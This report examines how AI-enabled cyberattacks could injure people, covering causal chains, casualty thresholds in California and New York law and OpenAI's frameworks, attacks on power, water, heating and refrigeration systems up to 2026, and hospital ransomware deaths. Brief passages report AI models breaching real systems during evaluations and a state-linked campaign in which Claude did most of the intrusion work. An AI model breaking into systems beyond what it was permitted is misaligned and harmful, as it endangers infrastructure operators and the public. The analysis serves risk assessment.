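# How AI-Enabled Digital Harm Could Lead to Physical Injury and Mass Casualties

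## How a digital act can injure people, and what counts as mass casualties

Digital harm is harm that begins with an act on a computer or network, such as an intrusion, a threat, a fraud or a false rumour. Usually the damage is limited to stolen records, lost money or disruption for whoever runs the system. Sometimes people are physically hurt, because a pump stops, a hospital loses access to its patients' records, or a frightened person harms themselves or someone else. Governments and AI companies now plan for the possibility of this happening to many people at once, and of artificial intelligence making it more likely.

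Concern has grown as AI models have become more capable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that another, unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic then found evidence of its own models breaching real-world systems during evaluations. A digital act is AI-assisted when people use AI for parts of the work, and AI-directed when the AI chooses and carries out most of the steps. After a break-in of either kind, much more would have to happen before anyone was injured.

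### Three routes to a body

One way a digital act can injure people is through an industrial control system, the set of computers that runs physical machinery such as pumps, turbines and valves. An intruder who gains access to one may be able to make the machinery do something dangerous. For example, someone could break into the controls of a ski lift and run it backwards at midday, causing chairs to pile up at the bottom station and putting a dozen skiers in hospital. Engineers would call the reversal a physical effect, meaning a change in the physical world that a digital act causes, even if the lift were empty and nobody were hurt.

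A digital act can also harm people by disrupting a service they need to stay alive, such as medical care, power, water or heat. In a hypothetical case, criminals seeking only money put ransomware (malicious software that locks an organisation's computers until it pays) on the network of a town's heating company in January. The heating fails, and three days later an 84-year-old man who lives alone dies of cold. He would probably have lived if the company's engineers had kept up their manual fallback, the ability to run the equipment by hand when its computers fail. Hospital deaths during ransomware attacks also belong to this route.

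The remaining route depends on how people respond. A victim of threats or fraud may harm themselves, or a rumour may move others to violence. Suppose an anonymous account posts a faked recording in which a shopkeeper seems to admit poisoning a child, and by evening a crowd has dragged him into the street and beaten him. It is much harder to say what the recording caused than if a machine had injured him, because the people in the crowd made their own decisions and had their own histories and grudges.

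These routes can combine. Power stations and communications networks need each other to work, which is called interdependence. A cascading failure is one that causes further failures, either in the same network or in others that depend on it. By starting a cascading failure, a single intrusion could damage machines in one place and cut off heat or medical care in another.

### The links in the chain

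Whatever the route, several things have to happen in turn before a digital act injures anyone. Someone has to gain access to a network or, if the route runs through people, to their attention. That access has to produce an effect, such as a lift reversing, the heating stopping or a crowd believing a recording. People have to be within reach of that effect. Finally, the safeguards have to fail, such as a mechanical brake with no connection to any computer, a neighbour with a wood stove, or a police officer who gets to the shop before the crowd.

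Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes such chains using terms from safety engineering. A hazard is a potential source of harm, an event is a change in circumstances, and a consequence is what the event leads to. For cyber offence, the hazard is a model with offensive skills and the event is an attack. Chin lists compromised infrastructure, disrupted supply chains and more international conflict as consequences, but not injuries or deaths. Chin notes that the path to harm is less direct than with a biological weapon, because the harm depends on what the attacker hits. A model's skill at breaking into systems is therefore evidence about access, but only partial evidence about the later links in the chain.

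AI helps with some links more than others. The usual measure is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available. On the routes through equipment and services, the clearest uplift is in getting access. On the route through people, AI can also help produce the effect, since a model can write the threat or fake the voice. AI cannot put more skiers on the lift, but it might help an attacker work out when the lift is full.

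Analysts often estimate the probability of a chain like this by giving each link a probability, assuming the earlier links have already gone wrong, and multiplying them. In an invented example, an intruder who makes one attempt against a ski lift has a 20% chance of getting access. With access, there is a 10% chance that the lift does something dangerous. If it does, there is a 30% chance that people are aboard, and if they are, a 5% chance that the brake and the staff both fail.

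0.20 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.0003

That is only about 1 attempt in 3,300. But suppose the figures are averages over all lifts, and that one lift in ten belongs to an operator who ran out of money years ago. The lack of money left that lift's network open, its controls out of date and its brake unserviced.

| Link | Average over all lifts | Neglected lifts (1 in 10) | Well-kept lifts (9 in 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
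| Intruder gets access | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Lift does something dangerous | 10% | 55% | 5% |
| People are aboard | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Brake and staff fail | 5% | 41% | 1% |
| Product of the four | 0.03% | 4.4% | 0.002% |

The averages in the first column are correct for each link. But the true chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen lift ends in injury is 0.44%, or about 1 in 226, because the chance is 4.4% for a tenth of lifts and almost zero for the rest. This is about fifteen times the first answer.

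The multiplication rule is correct, but it requires conditional probabilities, and the calculation used averages instead. Once an intruder has got in, the probability that the lift is a neglected one rises from 10% to about a third, so the chance of a dangerous movement is 21% rather than 10%. Of the lifts that then move dangerously, 84% are neglected, so the safeguards fail 35% of the time rather than 5%. Multiplying the averages understates the risk whenever one cause weakens several links together, such as a snowstorm that keeps the repair crew at home or a single software supplier behind both the controls and the alarms.

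The product of averages can also be too high. This happens if the worst-maintained lifts are too old to be connected to a network, because access and neglect then occur together less often than the averages imply. We can therefore conclude little from a low product until we have checked what the links have in common.

Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If each attempt has a 0.03% chance of causing an accident, a thousand independent attempts on randomly chosen lifts have about a 26% chance of causing at least one. If the chance per attempt is 0.44%, the total chance is nearly 99%. By making attempts easier, AI can raise the total risk even if each attempt is no more likely to cause an accident, and this effect may be larger than its effect on any single attempt.

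### One large event or many small ones

If a thousand attempts cause four lift accidents over a year, and each accident badly hurts fifteen people, there are sixty casualties but no single disaster. If the same four accidents happen on one Saturday because all four lifts had installed the same faulty update, the total is the same, but newspapers will report a catastrophe. Ambulances and hospitals must then treat all sixty people on the same day, and operators have less chance to learn from the first accident before the second. The law also treats the two cases differently.

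This report defines a mass-casualty event as a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an event that seriously injures 51 people qualifies even if nobody dies. Separate frauds or threats that each ruin or kill one person do not count as a mass-casualty event, however many there are, although together they may harm far more people than any explosion. Distinguishing the size of single events from the yearly total helps avoid a common mistake, which is to treat a large total as proof that a large single event is likely, or the lack of large events as proof that the total is small.

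Chin describes how minor disruptions can accumulate and weaken a society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Chin places this pattern under the gradual loss of human control over AI, and treats cyber offence as a linear path from cause to harm. That division seems too neat for attacks on infrastructure, where interdependence can turn a small failure into a disproportionately large one.

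Some events kill many people even though nobody can tell exactly which deaths they caused. Excess deaths are those above the number expected for that place and period had the event not happened. If a city expects 200 deaths in a January week and records 230 in a week without heating, it has 30 excess deaths. All 30 belong to one event, but a count based on death certificates alone might miss most of them.

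### Where laws and companies draw the line

The figure of 50 comes from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since 1 January 2026. The act requires certain developers of large AI models to disclose how they manage risk and to report some safety incidents (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025). It defines "catastrophic risk" as a real and foreseeable chance that a developer's model will play a significant part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes more than $1 billion in property loss or damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

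The statute's number applies only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. If a human gang used a model to write parts of its ransomware and sixty hospital patients died, the case would seem to fall outside the statute's definition because people directed the attack, while an AI-directed attack with the same death toll would fall inside it. This report's definition of a mass-casualty event uses the same number without the conditions, because the size of an event is a separate question from AI's part in it.

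The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, sets the same thresholds in nearly the same words. It also excludes a fall in the value of shares from property damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither statute's definitions explain what counts as a "single incident". If attackers reached forty hospitals through one software supplier, a court would have to decide whether that was one incident or forty.

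OpenAI sets a far higher threshold in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it uses to decide which AI capabilities need special safeguards. The framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This harm doesn't have to come from a single incident. But before OpenAI tracks a capability most closely, the risk must meet five criteria. One is that the harm is immediate or cannot be remedied, which makes harm that accumulates slowly less likely to qualify. Another is that the outcome is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools (the framework suggests those of 2021) and without frontier AI. Few accounts of AI-enabled harm try to meet this demanding test of uplift.

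OpenAI now has two thresholds for catastrophe. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy the new laws, includes risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in losses from one incident, and it allows for the older Preparedness Framework to define catastrophe differently. When OpenAI (2026) published the newer framework in May, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework may not last much longer, since the company announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would develop the framework further. Astra has since become the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. That level describes what a model can do, so reaching it does not imply that anyone has been hurt.

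Chin's threshold is higher still, with several million deaths given as an example of a catastrophe. The same attack could therefore be catastrophic under California's definition but fall below OpenAI's threshold and far below Chin's.

The financial thresholds make the definitions even harder to compare. California's two figures work out to $20 million per casualty. OpenAI's work out to $100 million, if "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means 200 billion. Real events follow neither ratio, because financial losses depend on the value of what stops and for how long, while deaths depend on how many people cannot survive an hour or a night without it. A day without card payments could cost billions and injure nobody, while sixty people could die in a large nursing home after the failure of a boiler that costs less than a family car to repair. Dollar losses are therefore not a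 reliable way to estimate deaths, and a cyberattack may be "catastrophic" in the legal sense without causing any casualties.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Three questions need separate answers in every case: whether a digital act caused the harm, whether AI mattered to it, and how many people it hurt. Few sources provide enough information to answer all three.

The best evidence that a digital act caused physical harm comes from investigations of damaged machinery, where engineers can sometimes trace events from an intruder's command to a broken part. Hospital mortality studies compare deaths during an attack with deaths at other times or in other places, so they can show that an attack caused deaths but not which ones. Research on power cuts can establish that people die when the electricity goes off, but most outages have nothing to do with hackers, so it covers what happens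 after the power fails and not how an attacker would gain access. Cause is hardest to establish in studies of harassment and incitement, because the victim may have had other troubles and the crowd other grievances.

AI's role in an attack is difficult to determine. Investigators may recover the malicious software and still not know whether a person or a model wrote it, and cases that predate current models show only what people managed without them. Experiments fill some of this gap. Researchers can measure a model's capability by testing whether it can break into a practice network, but to measure uplift they need a comparison group that attempts the same task without the model. These tests can't measure injury because they don't put anyone in danger.

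Direct evidence about the scale of harm is especially limited because mass-casualty events would be rare. Even twenty years without a disaster would offer limited reassurance, since that record is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly probability as high as 14%, assuming attackers' abilities did not change. For larger events, researchers use network theory, which can show how a local failure might spread if the network resembles the model, and scenario models, whose estimated death tolls are only as reliable as their assumptions. Pathway maps such as Chin's assign no probabilities. Engineering constraints narrow the range of plausible estimates, since an attacker cannot release more energy or poison than a site holds, and spare parts and repair crews determine how long people go without a service. Expert forecasts can cover any question, including those for which no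 data exist, and the main check on them is the accuracy of the same experts' earlier forecasts.

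## The record of cyberattacks that affected physical equipment

Attackers have been stopping or damaging machinery through its computers since at least 2010. None of the attacks described here is confirmed to have killed or injured anyone, though the evidence on hospital attacks, discussed later, points to greater harm. The lack of casualties could mean that machinery is hard to turn against people, that the attackers held back, or that the people nearby were lucky, and different cases support different explanations.

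### From Stuxnet to Lviv

Researchers discovered the malicious software Stuxnet in 2010, after it had reached the control systems of Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz. It destroyed centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 installed centrifuges. According to NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems*, the United States and Israel developed Stuxnet, which many people regard as the first cyber operation to cause physical destruction. Neither government has officially acknowledged it. There are no reports of injuries.

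In its annual report for 2014, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security described an intrusion at an unnamed steel mill that left staff unable to shut down a blast furnace properly, which caused heavy damage. The case is thinly documented. The office did not give the date of the attack or the length of the stoppage, and it mentioned no injuries.

Cyberattacks then caused two power cuts in Ukraine, a year apart. On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off about 225,000 customers of three electricity distribution companies. Engineers restored the power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. More than two months later, staff still had to operate some of the equipment manually. In December 2016, an attack on one substation near Kyiv cut off about a fifth of the city's electricity for roughly an hour. Dragos, an industrial security company, later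 argued that the attackers had also tried, and failed, to disable protective devices so that the grid would be damaged when engineers restored the power.

The attack with the greatest potential to kill took place at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. The intruders got into the plant's safety system, a separate set of controllers that stops the process when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. If they had disabled it without anyone noticing, a later fault or a second attack could have led to an explosion or a release of toxic gas. Instead, their software twice caused a fault that made the safety system shut the plant down, as it was designed to do. Nobody was hurt, largely because the attackers made this mistake. US prosecutors later charged an employee of a research institute linked to Russia's defence ministry.

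The incident in Oldsmar, a Florida city of about 15,000 people, probably does not belong in this record, though similar lists often include it. In February 2021 the county sheriff said that an intruder had raised the setting for a caustic chemical in the drinking water to more than a hundred times its normal level, and that an operator had seen the change as it happened and reversed it. Two years later the former city manager called the episode a "non-event" and suggested that an employee had made a mistake. The FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. Even by the sheriff's account, the water would have taken at least a day to reach customers and would have passed other checks on the way.

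In January 2024, a cyberattack on the district heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for nearly two days in sub-zero weather, according to Dragos. Of all these attacks, it deprived the most people of a service they could not easily replace. There are no confirmed deaths, but nobody appears to have published a count of excess deaths for those days.

### Poland, December 2025

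On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers broke the equipment grid operators use to monitor and control the sites, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked a program meant to destroy the organisation's data.

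A senior minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. This is hard to reconcile with CERT Polska's conclusion that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. The minister's figure is close to the number of people the large plant heats, so heating was probably the more serious worry. But losing the data would have left homes cold only if staff could not run the plant without it.

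The attackers did stop machinery at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. At about seven in the morning, they shut down its steam turbine and process-water treatment system, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026. Staff began restoring the controllers half an hour later, while the intruders were still in the network. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The Record reports that Poland attributed the main attacks to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026, but CERT Polska's follow-up does not attribute the attack on the smaller plant to anyone.

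### Water systems and a power plant, 2026

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 led to many more cyberattacks on equipment. In April, the US Environmental Protection Agency and three other agencies warned that an Iranian-affiliated campaign had disrupted some drinking water and wastewater systems (EPA, 2026).

On 26 and 27 July, attackers reached more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. Most confirmed cases involved technology that utilities use to monitor and control equipment remotely. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that the state counted every system where investigators confirmed malicious activity, whether or not water service was affected.

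Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, had one of the more serious outages. The attackers switched off the controls of its well and treatment plant, temporarily leaving the town with only the water in its tower, which usually holds about two days' supply. The city asked residents to use as little water as possible for a few hours. According to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*, workers noticed the fault before an automatic alert reached them, isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes. No resident lost water. The attack did not damage the plant or affect water quality, according to the city's statement in IBTimes UK's *Minnesota Water Systems Targeted in 'Coordinated Cyberattack'*.

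Water service also continued in larger places. Stengle and Tucker report that crews in Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, kept the water system running until its communications came back on Tuesday afternoon. South St. Paul switched to manual operation without interrupting service. Michigan reported attacks on nine systems and said all were operating safely, according to Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

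The effects were worse elsewhere. Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents by 30 July, according to a joint alert issued that day, FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). (A programmable logic controller is a small industrial computer that switches equipment such as pumps and valves.) Some utilities had flooding, and others lost pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) adds that some utilities had to issue boil-water notices and operate by hand for a sustained period. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later said attackers had targeted more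 than 100 water and wastewater systems during July. There was no confirmed widespread contamination.

It is still uncertain who carried out the Minnesota attacks. US intelligence officials thought Iran was probably responsible but had not reached a firm conclusion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). President Trump blamed the state's own government. CBS News reports that investigators also considered whether someone else had tried to make the attacks look Iranian to inflame the conflict.

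Also in July, a cyberattack shut down a small British power plant for four days. The Irish Times reported that the government confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" and said the wider energy system was never at risk. Almost all other details come from one newspaper, the Telegraph, which broke the story on 22 August and linked the attack to Iran. SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026) says British officials have given little detail to support a definite attribution. Neither account mentions injuries. The type of plant and the reason recovery took four days are unknown.

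### The refrigerator attacks

On the night of 11 October, attackers overrode the temperature controls of refrigerators and freezers at about 700 sites in France. Most were supermarkets, but they also included butchers, a slaughterhouse and food-processing plants. *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) reports that the French authorities counted at least 15 fires, while Cybernews' *France points the finger at Iran over fridge attacks* puts the number at around 20. Several small hydroelectric plants had moderate disruption at the same time.

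At one supermarket near Bordeaux, the cold room reached 50°C and set off the sprinklers, which flooded the stockroom, according to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*. A delivery driver found the flooding at four in the morning, and the manager thought the attack had started at about eleven the night before. The head of the Intermarché chain put the nationwide losses at tens of millions of euros for a single day.

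On 2 November a second wave of attacks hit businesses in at least 11 European countries. TechCentral.ie reports that the Swedish chain ICA had trouble at 23 stores, eight of which had to throw food away. A butcher in Athens found a refrigeration unit set to 150°C, and a technician needed two hours to regain control of it, though the meat survived, according to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know*.

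The most dangerous part of the November wave involved three sites of the French national blood service, where cold rooms held donors' samples and plasma for transfusions and medicines. A French newspaper reported that the attackers had changed the temperature setting in some rooms from −30°C to 110°C. The service monitored the rooms independently of the company that supplied the refrigeration controls, and staff moved the stock in time. It lost no blood products, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Des chambres froides de l'Établissement français du sang victimes d'une cyberattaque*.

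On 9 November, France blamed a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for the October attacks. French investigators cited the unit's known infrastructure, the pattern of its earlier intrusions and traces of Farsi, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. US intelligence agencies also suspected Iran, but with "low confidence", according to a journalist quoted by Cybernews. Two Russian hacktivist groups had claimed responsibility for the refrigerator attacks a week earlier, but security researchers doubted their claims. The French findings do not cover the November wave, which has no official attribution yet.

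These accounts include no reports of injury. The October fires broke out overnight, when few people would have been in the shops. Fifteen fires without an injury is also weak evidence that such fires are harmless. If each fire had an independent 18% chance of injuring someone, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the fifteen did.

### AI's part in the attacks

The table sets out what investigators and journalists have established about each case.

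| Case | Physical effect | Duration | Reach | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, found 2010 | Centrifuges destroyed | Months | About 1,000 machines | None; predates current AI |
| German steel mill, 2014 | Blast furnace damaged | Not published | One plant | None; predates current AI |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Power cut | Up to about 6 hours | 225,000 customers | None; predates current AI |
| Kyiv, 2016 | Power cut | About 1 hour | A fifth of the city's supply | None; predates current AI |
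| Saudi plant, 2017 | Two emergency shutdowns | Not published | One plant | None; predates current AI |
| Lviv, 2024 | Heating lost | Nearly 2 days | Over 600 apartment buildings | None reported |
| Poland, 2025 | Turbine stopped; remote control lost | Brief at the heat plant | No customers lost heat or power | None shown in the stoppage |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Pumps stopped, pressure lost, flooding | 90 minutes in Braham | Over 100 systems targeted | None shown |
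| British power plant, July 2026 | Generator stopped | 4 days | No wider power loss | Unknown |
| Refrigerators, October 2026 | Food spoiled, at least 15 fires | Overnight | About 700 French sites | No evidence of any |
| Refrigerators, November 2026 | Food spoiled | Hours | Over 100 European sites | No evidence of any |

CERT Polska concluded with high confidence that the attackers had automated their changes to network devices at the smaller Polish heat plant. This does not show that they used AI, because programmers have been writing ordinary scripts that can do this for decades.

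The Korea Times quotes two experts on the refrigerator attacks. Paul Chichester, director of operations at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that "this wasn't an AI attack", and Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace said that the techniques did not require AI. The attackers exploited old equipment with known flaws and default passwords. Both experts spoke the day after the second wave, so a later investigation could still find that AI helped with some of the preparation.

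The strongest evidence linking AI to attacks on industrial equipment comes from an advisory that five US agencies published on 19 August. *Defending Against an Active Threat* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) reported that attackers were using AI to write scripts against a common make of industrial controller, and disguising the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. Energy, water, chemical and food companies were among the main targets. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring these systems and preparing to disrupt them later. In this report's terms, the attackers were using AI for the first link of the chain, getting access.

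The advisory does not show that AI caused the July water outages. The scripts were for one manufacturer's controllers, while the FBI and EPA had seen the July attacks only on another manufacturer's, and the agencies' alert does not mention AI. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* confuses the two manufacturers' controllers by describing the scripts' target as a device with a key role in the water attacks. The same attackers may have been responsible for both the scripts and the July attacks, but there is no public evidence that they used AI in July.

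How much the scripts helped the attackers is also unclear. The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed, but they did not compare these attackers with others working without AI. An expert at the security company Nozomi told Axios that attackers might once have needed to buy the equipment or study its manuals. Skipping those steps helps when the equipment is unfamiliar, but it matters less when the password is still the factory default. For badly protected sites, AI's main effect may be to let the same people attack more of them.

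The best-documented AI-directed attack was an espionage campaign that had no physical effect. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about thirty organisations, including chemical manufacturers, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The model also made things up, including passwords that did not work. The campaign is good evidence that AI can do most of the work of breaking in. But because the group was after information, the campaign provides little evidence about whether AI can use that access to make machinery move dangerously. Laboratory tests address that question more directly.

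### Why casualties stayed low

Manual operation helped most in attacks on electricity and water systems. Ukrainian engineers closed switches by hand in 2015, and staff in South St. Paul ran their water system by hand in 2026. The FBI and EPA found that the damage at each utility depended partly on whether staff could run it manually. It also depended on what the controller did, since losing a device that only monitors a pump is much less serious than losing the one that runs it.

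Stored supplies gave people time to use the fallback. Braham had water in its tower, a warm building takes hours to cool, and a full freezer stays cold for a while after the compressor stops. These stores help even before anyone notices a fault, while a repair crew can't start until someone does. But they only delay the harm, and in Lviv the repair took longer than a building stays warm.

These two barriers are weaker when many places fail together. If thirty towns depended on one contractor whose only crew could repair two towns a day, and each town had two days of water in its tower, the crew would reach only four towns before the towers ran dry. The other twenty-six would have to run their systems by hand, and the last would wait fifteen days for its repair. In July, many of the utilities had staff who could do the work themselves. The example is still realistic, because the FBI and EPA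 warned that when outside contractors provide similar set-ups to many customers, attackers could repeat a success across them.

Safety devices also prevented harm because they were independent. The blood service's monitoring did not rely on the refrigeration supplier, and a sprinkler can work without the computer that runs the freezer. Attackers can sometimes reach the safeguards too, as they did at the Saudi plant. Stuxnet hid its effects from the operators, who might otherwise have stopped the centrifuges. In July 2026, CISA warned that Iranian hackers had altered controllers in ways that let equipment enter unsafe conditions without alerting anyone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

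Most of the targets in 2026 were small. If Braham's tower had run dry, 1,700 people would have needed bottled water, which a few trucks could have delivered. No attack in the record came close to the $100 billion grid scenario discussed later. But small sites tend to have the same equipment and the same weak passwords, so an attacker who can break into one can often break into hundreds. SecurityWeek reports that Phil Tonkin of Dragos, discussing the British power plant, called such attacks "very repeatable". Seven hundred small attacks in one night are a national event, even if each shop has to deal only with its own damage.

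The attackers' restraint is the hardest factor to judge, because cautious and incompetent attackers leave similar evidence. In Minnesota the intruders mostly locked operators out of their controllers, and there is no sign that they tried to poison anyone. They may have held back deliberately or done what was easiest. Restraint is a less convincing explanation in the Saudi and Polish cases. Whoever interfered with the Saudi safety system accepted a risk of killing the plant's workers, and the attackers in Poland chose a heat plant in freezing weather. In those two cases, people were unharmed because of a programming error, security software and an alert night shift.

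### What the record may be missing

The published cases are a biased sample because attacks can be mistaken for ordinary faults. Operators at the smaller Polish heat plant blamed the stoppage on a contractor who was doing maintenance that day, and they reported it only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the others that day, but it took more than three months to prove it. The attackers had destroyed much of the evidence, and the operators unintentionally deleted more when they reset the controllers to get the plant running. Without the other attacks, the stoppage would probably have remained recorded as an engineer's mistake.

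Other cases were also slow to become public. The British shutdown took about a month. Refrigerators failed at at least half a dozen US military grocery stores in August 2026, and by October investigators were treating the failures as a suspected cyberattack, according to The Straits Times. Information about water utilities is especially incomplete. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that only about 420 of the roughly 151,000 US water plants, or one in 360, take part in WaterISAC, the sector's main programme for sharing security information. The share is about one in 120 if we count only the third of plants that serve residential communities all year.

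Under-reporting probably hides small events much more than large ones, because a utility can restart a pump without telling anyone but cannot conceal fifty deaths. The record is therefore reasonable evidence that no cyberattack on industrial equipment has yet caused an obvious disaster, but it is poor evidence of how often such attacks succeed. It could still miss a deadly attack if investigators recorded the resulting explosion or fire as an accident. Industrial accidents are common enough that one more would not raise suspicion, and the fire might destroy the controllers and any evidence of the attack stored on them.

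Near misses also make the record less reassuring. The Saudi attack reached a safety system, and the November wave reached stores of plasma. A small change in either case, such as attack software that worked properly or a technician who responded more slowly, could have led to injuries or a shortage of treatment. The lack of harm was not always by design, so the past fifteen years are a weaker guide to the next few. These cases suggest that the chance of serious harm per attack is low but not negligible, and the number of attacks is rising.

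War might remove whatever restraint attackers have shown. FBI deputy director Christopher Raia told Congress in November 2026 that Iran, Russia and North Korea seek access to US infrastructure that they could use in a future crisis or conflict, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*. The attack that cut heating in Lviv came in the second winter of a full-scale war. The attacks attributed to Iran became more frequent and had more physical effects after February 2026, but the known ones hit water controllers and freezers and did not cause mass casualties. Either Iran was still holding back, or it lacked access to more dangerous systems.

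Fear of retaliation may restrain a government, but only if the government expects its victims to identify it. In Minnesota, investigators could not rule out an impostor. In France, two groups of hackers claimed responsibility for attacks that the government blamed on someone else. Four weeks after the October fires, the Americans still had low confidence about who was responsible. An attacker who expects that much doubt has less reason to avoid killing people.

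## Hospital ransomware and patient deaths

Ransomware attacks on hospitals have very probably killed people, while nobody has shown that the attacks on machinery have done so. The strongest evidence is statistical. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) compared hundreds of thousands of American hospital admissions and found that patients already in hospital when an attack began were about a third more likely to die there. Relatives, journalists and hospitals have also linked a few individual deaths to attacks, but the quality of the evidence varies widely.

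### What stops working

Hospital staff use computers to look up a patient's allergies, order a scan, read a blood result and call a colleague to the bedside, and ransomware can stop all of this at once. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 studies of attacks in 13 countries and posts by patients and staff on Reddit. During attacks, staff who missed a patient's allergy at admission were unlikely to discover it later on the ward. Some doctors had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. Spinal surgeons who could not see a patient's scans risked operating on the wrong part of the spine. One clinician on Reddit reported a four-hour delay in results for troponin, a protein that doctors measure to diagnose heart attacks.

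Delay is most dangerous after a stroke, a cardiac arrest or a major injury, when minutes matter. It harms people with cancer more slowly, because tumour cells can regrow during a gap in radiotherapy. A radiology white paper, *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, describes attacks on a company that stored radiotherapy data for more than 40 health systems. One of those systems had to stop treating more than 200 people with cancer for over a week and sent patients elsewhere in the area.

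Straw and colleagues collected 316 such harms. The collection shows what can go wrong but not how often, and many harms are never recorded. Hospitals usually log adverse events on the same computers that the attackers have disabled, and some staff wrote on Reddit that they feared losing their jobs if they reported problems.

Attacks also divert ambulances, because a hospital that has lost its records or scanners often asks crews to take emergencies elsewhere. In the first week of an attack, emergency departments received 26% fewer patients by ambulance, and revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44%, according to an earlier working paper of the same title by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay. The detour may add only a few minutes in a city, but *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024) found that the nearest hospital that had not been attacked was four to seven times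 as far away for rural hospitals as for urban ones.

This might still not have raised the death rate, because American hospitals give patients a good deal of treatment that does not help them. McGlave and colleagues cite research in which heart patients received less intensive treatment while senior cardiologists were away at conferences, but died no more often than usual.

### Counting deaths among patients already in hospital

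Hannah Neprash told Tradeoffs (2023), a health policy podcast, that the idea for the study came from a ransom negotiator's remark that attacks were essentially impossible to predict. If a hospital cannot predict an attack, it cannot transfer its frailest patients the week before, so the timing is close to random. The researchers tested this and found that, among hospitals that were attacked, none of ten measures from the week before, including patient numbers and death rates, helped predict when the attack would happen.

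The researchers built a database of ransomware attacks on American healthcare providers from 2016 to 2021, using a security company's records, breach reports to the government and news coverage. They then linked the hospitals in it to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. These claims record whether each patient left hospital alive.

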